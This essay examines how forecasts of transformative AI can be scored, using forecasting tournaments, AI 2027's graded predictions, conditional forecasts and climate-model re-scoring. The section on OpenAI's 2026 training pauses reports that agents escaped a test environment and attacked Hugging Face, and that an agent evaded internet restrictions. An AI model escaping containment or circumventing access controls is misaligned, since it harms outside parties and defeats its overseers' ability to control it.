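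A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, who have outstanding records on questions about world events. By mid-2025, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports, 38 of the questions had resolved. Four concerned AI, and the institute compared the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

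| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes surprised both groups. If the outcomes had been independent, they would favour the experts' probabilities over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1, but rapid improvement in language models drove all four, so the true ratio is much lower.

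The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world had by 2024. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did much better than educated members of the public but didn't beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that assumed current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend formula either.

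In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Anyone who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have predicted progress well.

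Todd included his own misses. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

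Todd's comparison is informal, and he chose which forecasts to include. He also lists a correct prediction, shared by most forecasters, that AI wouldn't yet have had large effects on GDP or employment. Still, contests and panels from 2021 to 2026 erred in the same direction on benchmarks, and forecasters should adjust for such a consistent error. Todd says he had done so by the end of 2025. His earlier forecasts were about halfway between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one after it.

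### Forecasters who expect AI soon

People with short timelines have predicted benchmark results more accurately, but not because they always expected more progress. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed 421 people's forecasts for 2025 from a survey by the AI Digest newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Some also gave 80% intervals, which should contain the true answer 80% of the time.

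| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that held the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
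| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On average, about 77% of the intervals contained the outcome, which is close to the ideal. But only 58% of the revenue intervals did, so many people were overconfident on the question closest to AI's economic effects. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models in several areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for autonomy. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to prove much.

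*AI 2027* has the best-known track record. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated a pace for each of the scenario's numerical predictions, where 100% meant that events had kept up with the scenario and 50% meant that they had moved half as fast. The aggregate, averaged over categories, was about 65%. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought these were worse measures. In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to 70–90%.

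The accuracy of the individual predictions varied a lot. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The length of coding task that AI could complete was growing at 104% of the pace in the authors' intended projection, or 66% of the pace in the published graph, which contained an error.

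If progress ran at 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's final stage, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of happening within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought mid-2028 to mid-2030 was more realistic because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecast, but a pace of 65% is consistent with Alexander's suggestion that the scenario be read as faster than about 80% of the possibilities. On that reading, reality should fall behind the scenario about four times in five. The grade is also no test of the scenario's most disputed part, in which AI research speeds itself up during 2027.

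The closest thing to a test of that part came in November 2026, and the AI Futures Project did badly. Even under its most aggressive August model, the 1.7-fold speed-up that the group inferred from METR's report had less than a 4% chance. That result would shift the odds toward a rival who had given it 20% by a factor of at least 5. Lifland and colleagues accepted that their model had been wrong but found no firm explanation. Until November, even Kokotajlo had put the median for a Superhuman AI Researcher around the end of 2028.

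But the outcome is itself an estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and calculated that scores on a capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, as METR guessed, 1.9 implies an AI-driven factor of about 1.7, but 1.4 implies only about 1.3. Outsiders can't easily judge between these figures because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

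The November forecast was also the group's third in 2026 to move to earlier dates, after those in April and August. If the next few revisions also move earlier, the evidence of bias will be much stronger.

### From benchmarks to transformative AI

A forecaster with a good record on AI benchmarks has shown that she can predict test scores. To predict when transformative AI will arrive, she also has to know which scores, if any, would mean that it was close. Forecasters who agree about next year's scores can still infer arrival dates from them that are decades apart.

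Two of the reviews compared forecasters' near-term accuracy with their long-term views and found little or no connection. Among the AI Digest's forecasters, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later predicted benchmark results about equally well. Epoch AI points out that someone can have long timelines because she thinks benchmarks mean little, without expecting slow progress on them. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. We therefore can't yet use near-term results to decide which side to believe about the long term.

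Sarma and colleagues add that nobody has yet had an AGI forecast resolve, and that good calibration on short-term, precise questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones. There is no evidence about whether AI researchers' knowledge of the subject or superforecasters' skill at forecasting matters more for predicting AGI. In an older analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, experts' predictions could not be distinguished from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

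Better forecasters won't necessarily solve this. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but researchers still need to learn how their performance declines on less traditional ones, such as conditional questions.

Benchmark results are still some evidence about timelines. A forecaster who gave a late date because she expected AI to be unable to do advanced mathematics until the 2050s no longer has that reason. Measures closer to the disputed step, such as revenue and how much AI speeds up AI research, are more useful. Forecasters with short timelines have also found these the hardest to predict, and both revenue and the November speed-up were higher than they expected.

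### Are these probabilities too poorly grounded for policy?

Some critics think that no such record could justify using certain AI probabilities in government. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, directed this objection at estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail:

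- She can point to how often similar events have happened, but there are no similar events.
- She can derive the probability from a trusted theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts, but no such theory exists for AI.
- She can ask people to trust her judgment because of her track record, but skill at predicting elections or benchmarks may not extend to extinction.

The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny risk of extinction. But that estimate would apply to today's technology, not the future systems that people fear.

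Narayanan and Kapoor also show that scoring rules barely detect exaggerated estimates of rare events. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything but never reports less than 1%. An observer would need about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% sure of seeing a perfect forecaster outscore this one. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people an explanation, and that a number nobody can justify or check doesn't provide one.

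This argument is much weaker against timelines, because a 45% chance of arrival by 2027 isn't a rare-event estimate. If the real chance were much smaller, a few such forecasts could reveal the exaggeration. For example, if someone gives 45% to each of ten unrelated events that really have a 10% chance, and one of them happens, the evidence favours 10% over 45% by 19 to 1. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of AI milestones, and agree that success with some milestones is evidence of skill with others, but they object that the outcomes being forecast are vague or trivial. In 2024 Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity by graduate exams, which they thought were little evidence of whether AI could replace workers.

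Their first two objections do apply to transformative AI, which has no close precedent and no accepted theory. Their advice to trust forecasting experts over AI experts has also held up poorly. On the four AI questions that have since resolved, the outcomes surprised the superforecasters more than they surprised the AI experts.

Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replied that probabilities are useful for policy even when the events are rare or unique. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) argues that they let us hold people accountable by tracking who predicts AI progress well, and that they complement scenarios and predictions in words. If officials stopped using numbers, they would still act on beliefs about how likely things are, but nobody could score those beliefs.

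A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in the essay's claim that restrictions on AI are unnecessary. The essay recommends policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader wanted policies that would also help if it were high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. This is a political view, and a better estimate of the risk wouldn't settle it.

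### Ranges instead of single numbers

Another response is to ask forecasters for more than one number, because someone who has studied AI for years and someone who is guessing can both say 45%. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants experts to report how much of their answer comes from ignorance. His paper *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) gives the example of a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, which he calls the belief, and at most 4/6, the plausibility. Someone who had to give one probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

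In Lohn's system an expert divides 100% among the evidence for an event, the evidence against it, and ignorance. The probability is the evidence for it as a share of all the evidence. Applied to arrival by the end of 2027, these two opinions both give 45%:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed forecaster | 45% | 55% | 0% | 45% | 45% |
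| Mostly ignorant forecaster | 9% | 11% | 80% | 9% | 89% |

The method can also show where people disagree. In one study, a group worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same belief, 0.05%, and differ only in how much evidence they see against a catastrophe and how much they think they don't know. He doesn't claim that this explains their forecasts, since nobody asked the groups about it.

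Ranges have drawbacks, some of which Lohn acknowledges. Experts have less practice with ranges than with probabilities, and there are several ways to combine their answers. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. Their combined belief is 32% if the rest of each expert's belief is ignorance, but only 3% or 4%, depending on the formula, if the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe.

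A wide range is also hard to test. Nobody can score "9% to 89%" with the Brier score until someone picks a number inside it, and a forecaster who never picks one can never score badly. A government deciding how much to spend on preparing for 2027 has to act as though some number were roughly right. Lohn therefore wants officials to keep asking for a probability, and also to ask how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against. The probability goes on the forecaster's record, and officials can use the other two answers to judge how easily new evidence could change the probability.

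## How can forecasters be held to account when policy changes the outcome?

A forecaster gives transformative AI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows development. In the spring of 2027, several governments cap the size of training runs, and 2028 begins without transformative AI. Marking her forecast as a miss would be unfair, because she made no claim about a world with a cap. But if people cancel the forecast because its condition wasn't met, they may never be able to test her, since somebody will have slowed some part of AI development in almost any year.

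Cancelling forecasts selectively can also make a bad forecaster look good. Suppose she gives a 60% chance to each of ten events and only three happen. If she persuades people to cancel five of her seven misses because a policy prevented those events, she is left with three successes out of five, which is exactly 60%. A fair rule would also cancel her successes whenever the forecast's condition wasn't met.

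### The excuses that experts make

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts about politics and economics from 284 experts over nearly two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that experts whose forecasts had failed seldom concluded that they had misunderstood the world, and instead gave reasons why the failure didn't count. Experts whose forecasts had come true rarely suggested they had been lucky. The excuses were most common among "hedgehogs", Tetlock's name for experts who explain most things with one big idea. Hedgehogs were also less accurate than "foxes", who draw on many ideas.

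Four of these excuses often come up in arguments about AI timelines, and each is sometimes legitimate:

- "The conditions were not met." This is fair if the forecaster stated the condition in advance and somebody else can confirm that it failed.
- "Only the timing was off." This is fair if she gave later dates a reasonable share of her probability and said how late would be too late. Kokotajlo's August forecast for Automated Coder has such a limit, because he gave only a 10% chance to anything after April 2030.
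- "It almost happened." Quebec voted against independence in 1995 by about one percentage point, so someone who had predicted independence could fairly call it a near miss. But a forecaster who wants credit for near misses should also give some up for successes that nearly failed.
- "It was the right mistake." An expert who had overestimated the Soviet Union's strength could say that underestimating it would have been more dangerous. This can justify a decision, since it is sensible to prepare for a 10% chance of disaster. It can't justify telling people that the chance is 60%.

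Some experts also said that improbable things sometimes happen. This is always true, so the only way to test the excuse is to check the forecaster's calibration over many forecasts.

### Did OpenAI's pauses break the condition?

Events in 2026 tested the first excuse. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts assumed that AI would develop as fast as technically feasible, and its November forecast assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown". That year OpenAI twice paused some of its most advanced work.

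In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, though smaller-scale training continued. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) reports that on 20 September another agent got around the company's internet restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. This time OpenAI stopped all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training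 resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

Taken literally, the condition "as fast as is technically feasible" was not met either time. OpenAI could have kept training, and wrote in August that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". A defender of the condition might reply that repairing the test environment is part of the technical job, because a company can't do useful work with agents that keep escaping. A bigger problem with the literal reading is that every company could go a little faster by testing its models less, so the condition would never hold and nobody could score a forecast that depends on it.

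"No substantial deliberate slowdown" holds up better. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, affected one company and left some of its research running. OpenAI's main rival carried on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its own report were followed. Both pauses ended before the AI Futures Project made its November forecast, so the project could allow for them and can't use them to excuse a wrong forecast.

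Anthropic's own delay is harder to classify. At the end of November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 staff to safety work. If the November forecast fails, the forecasters could point out that Amodei used the same word, "substantial", as their condition. A critic could answer that six weeks may be substantial in a race between companies but not in a forecast about a whole year.

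A rough calculation supports the critic. Suppose a forecaster gives a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) a 60% chance of arriving in 2027, spread evenly over the year. If all progress toward SAR were delayed by 25 days, the chance would fall to about 56%, and a six-week delay would lower it to about 53%. The real effects are probably smaller, because other companies kept working. Neither delay would explain much if SAR hadn't arrived by the end of 2028.

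### What a usable condition needs

A forecast's condition needs a threshold, a date and a judge so that people can apply it without arguing. For example, a forecaster could say that her condition fails if at least two of the three companies with the strongest models stop training their most capable models for more than 90 days each during 2027. A six-week pause at one company would not be enough, and neither would a pause that began in December, because fewer than 90 days of the year would remain.

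The threshold should use something outsiders can measure and compare. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits that AI developers would promise not to cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. He would base them partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) objects that perplexity is usually averaged per token, the unit of text a model processes, and that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, so the companies' scores can't be compared directly.

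Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 260 units, but one splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 200. The first has an average error of 2 per token and the second 1.3, so the second looks much better. Measuring error per character would fix this, but outsiders still couldn't check OpenAI's figures because they come from its private code, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese news report.

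Whoever judges whether a forecast's condition has been met should not be the forecaster, an AI company or anyone with money on the result. The judge should also rule every few months, before anyone knows whether AI will arrive in time. If she waits until the end, everyone will know which forecasters her ruling would save from being marked wrong.

### How climate scientists re-score old projections

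Climate scientists have faced this problem for decades. Future warming depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit, which depends partly on policy, and climate scientists have no special skill at predicting policy. They therefore publish projections, which estimate the warming that would follow from each of several possible emission paths. An old projection can turn out wrong because of bad physics or a bad guess about emissions.

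Zeke Hausfather and colleagues separated the two in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020). They compared 17 projections from models published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed. For ten of the 17, the difference between projected and actual warming was not statistically significant.

They then allowed for the difference between the emissions that modellers had assumed and what had really happened. To do this, they used forcing, which is the change in the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it. For each projection, and for the real world, they calculated:

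Warming per doubling of carbon dioxide = F × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the warming over the period, ΔF is the change in forcing, and F is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, about 3.7 watts per square metre. On this second test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

The best-known example is a 1988 projection by the NASA scientist James Hansen and colleagues. The scenario Hansen considered most plausible projected about 50% more warming than occurred, largely because he overestimated future levels of methane and of CFCs, which governments restricted under the Montreal Protocol. His model's warming for a given amount of forcing was consistent with what happened, so the error in his temperatures did not show that his physics was wrong.

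The modellers had published their assumptions in advance, and Hausfather and colleagues applied the same test to every projection, so this isn't an excuse made up afterwards. The method is still limited because scientists are unsure exactly how large past forcing was. Dividing warming by forcing can also mislead when forcing changes suddenly, because the oceans take time to warm.

### The argument over "business as usual"

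A misleading name for a condition can undo much of this care. Many researchers and journalists described RCP8.5, the highest of the four standard emission paths, as "business as usual". In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), Hausfather and Glen Peters objected that the path was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future. It included a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, which they considered implausible.

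Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the path in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020), finding that it came within 1% of the world's total emissions from 2005 to 2020. Hausfather and Peters replied that the totals matched because emissions from fossil fuels had been lower than in RCP8.5 while emissions from land use, such as clearing forests, had been higher. They expected actual emissions to diverge from the path.

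The two sides had 15 years of emissions data and still disagreed about whether a path had described the world. "No slowdown" is much vaguer, and it could cause the same confusion if people start calling it "the default", as though it were also the most likely outcome.

### Re-scoring AI forecasts

An evaluator could use the climate method on AI by comparing progress with the computing power and research effort that companies actually used. For example, a forecaster might expect an AI capability index to rise by 30 points by the end of 2027, assuming that computing power grows 16-fold, or four doublings. She therefore expects 7.5 points per doubling. A treaty might then limit the growth to fourfold, or two doublings.

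If the index rises by 15 points, she was wrong about the treaty but right about the technology. If it rises by only 8 points, she was also too optimistic about the technology, and she can't blame the treaty for that error. She would have to publish her assumption about computing power in advance, because otherwise she could later choose whichever figure made her look right.

The AI Futures Project's model could allow this kind of test. Since August it has explicitly simulated the leading company's training run, partly to estimate what would happen if a policy reduced the available computing power. An evaluator could later enter the real figures and see how much of any forecasting error remained.

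The comparison with climate is imperfect because anyone can measure the carbon dioxide in the air, but companies keep much of their spending on computing power secret. Research effort is even harder to measure. Outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic's move of 100 people to safety will slow its other research. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, which leaves less for everything else.

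AI can also do research, so research effort is partly a result of AI progress as well as a cause of it. Suppose a forecaster fails to predict that AI will double the speed of AI research. If an evaluator adjusts the forecast for all the research that was done, the adjustment will remove most of the forecaster's error, even though the speed-up is what she got wrong. The evaluator should therefore adjust for people's decisions about computing power and staff, but not for the extra research that AI does.

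A slowdown may also change how well companies use the resources they have, as chip export controls may have done in China. Even a perfect adjustment for the slowdown would let us test only forecasts of AI capability, not forecasts of when AI will transform the economy.

### People who give no numbers

None of these methods works on someone who argues about timelines without giving a date or a probability. One example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's response to a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. The report estimated when transformative AI would arrive by comparing the computing power needed to train it with biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain does over a lifetime. Cotra's median was about 2050. Yudkowsky thought her premises were clearly false, and that saying "I don't know" was better than giving a bad estimate. When pressed about which way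 she was wrong, he said her timelines were too long.

A critic replied that Yudkowsky had made predictions anyway. He had a bet about 2030 with the economist Bryan Caplan, had tweeted about children not living to see kindergarten, and had argued much harder against late dates than against early ones. The critic inferred from this a median of 2028 to 2030 for AI capable of destroying humanity. If such AI arrived after 2037, which the critic thought had close to a 50% chance of happening, Yudkowsky's implied forecast would look worse than Cotra's explicit one.

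The evidence for such a precise date is weak. In 2017 Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by the start of 2030. Ignoring interest, this is a good bet for Yudkowsky only if he thinks the chance of disaster is above 50%. But he also has the money for 13 years, and repaying double after that is like borrowing at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone willing to borrow at that rate could accept the bet without expecting any disaster.

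His choice of opponents is also hard to interpret. He might have argued against late dates because he expected AI soon, or because he thought late dates made people complacent. A fair judge would hold him only to the weakest claim his words imply. By telling Cotra that her timelines were too long, he implied that AI was more likely than not to arrive before about 2050. If it arrives in 2060, that should count against him, but he never committed to 2029.

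People who dislike giving dates can easily say something more specific about their views. An interviewer could ask Yudkowsky in which year he would start to be surprised that AI hadn't arrived. Another participant in the dispute suggested that a critic of an argument for late AI could say, "If AGI does come late, this won't be the reason." The critic would then be making a claim about the argument without giving a timeline, although nobody could check the claim unless AGI came late.

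### Public ledgers of AI forecasts

Some websites now record people's predictions about AI. The AI Prophecy Index tracks 56 predictions by Cotra, the researcher Carl Shulman and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner. It marks a prediction right or wrong only when the public record is specific enough, and calculates each person's hit rate from their settled predictions.

A hit rate leaves out how confident the forecaster was. Cotra gave about an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of the year. If it didn't, the index would count one miss, the same as if she had been certain.

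The index's entries for 2026 and 2027 also have no separate place for conditions, which matters for at least one prediction. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that, given AI companies' security at the time, key AGI breakthroughs would probably leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. The index's April 2026 assessment found that companies had substantially improved their security since his warning, but left the prediction open until the original deadline. If no leak occurred, the index could record a miss even though the condition had failed, perhaps partly because companies listened to him.

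Another entry shows how a verdict can depend on the judge. Aschenbrenner predicted that major technology companies would reach $100 billion in annual AI revenue by mid-2026. The index marked this as confirmed because the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google and Amazon together made more than $270 billion a year. Much of that money comes from ordinary storage and computing, and the index acknowledges that the companies don't report AI revenue separately. The total therefore doesn't show that the prediction is right, though it may well be.

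AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links news stories to numbered claims. For example, when Anthropic released agents that can review and approve changes to code, the site linked the story to a claim about superhuman coders in 2027. It also covered Nvidia's decision in November to stop shipping AI chips to four countries in South-East Asia after the United States tightened its rules, but did not link that story to a claim. The rules were aimed at China, so they may not affect forecasts about American companies. But anyone keeping a ledger of conditional forecasts would need to track rule changes like this one, because they can determine which forecasts still count.

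### Rewriting a vague claim

To make the claim "It will arrive in 2027 unless somebody slows development" testable, the forecaster first has to replace "it" with a milestone that judges can observe. The version below uses her earlier probabilities, and the other details are invented.

| Part of the claim | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Event | By 31 December 2027, one AI system completes at least 80 of 100 AI research projects without human help, and as well as a strong human team |
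| Slowdown | During 2027, at least two of the three companies with the strongest models stop training their most capable models for more than 90 days each |
| Chance of a slowdown | 30% |
| Chance of the event without a slowdown | 60% |
| Chance of the event with a slowdown | 10% |
| Unconditional chance of the event | 45% |
| Nearer indicators, for 30 June 2027 | 65% that an AI system completes 40 of the projects; 50% that an outside evaluator finds that AI has made research at one company at least three times as fast |
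| Judge | Three people with no ties to the forecaster or to AI companies, who choose the projects in advance, keep them secret, and rule on the slowdown every three months |

Whatever happens, the judges can now score something. The table below gives the Brier scores for her four main probabilities, where lower is better.

| What happens in 2027 | Chance of slowdown (30%) | Unconditional (45%) | Without slowdown (60%) | With slowdown (10%) |
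|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown, event happens | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.16 | Cancelled |
| No slowdown, event doesn't happen | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.36 | Cancelled |
| Slowdown, event happens | 0.49 | 0.30 | Cancelled | 0.81 |
| Slowdown, event doesn't happen | 0.49 | 0.20 | Cancelled | 0.01 |

If there is a slowdown and the event doesn't happen, nobody can count the 60% against her, because it assumed no slowdown. She still scores badly for thinking a slowdown unlikely, but well for expecting that one would prevent the event. If the event happens despite a slowdown, she scores very badly for giving it only a 10% chance in that case.

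A government couldn't rely on her 60% and 10% to decide whether to impose a slowdown, because they also reflect what she would infer about the speed of progress if a slowdown happened.

A forecaster who is almost sure that there will be a slowdown can exaggerate the chance of AI without one, because the judges will probably cancel that forecast. The June indicators make exaggerating riskier. If she gives a 95% chance of AI without a slowdown but expects it to complete only 10 of the 100 projects by June, readers can ask her in January how it would get from 10 to 80 in six months.
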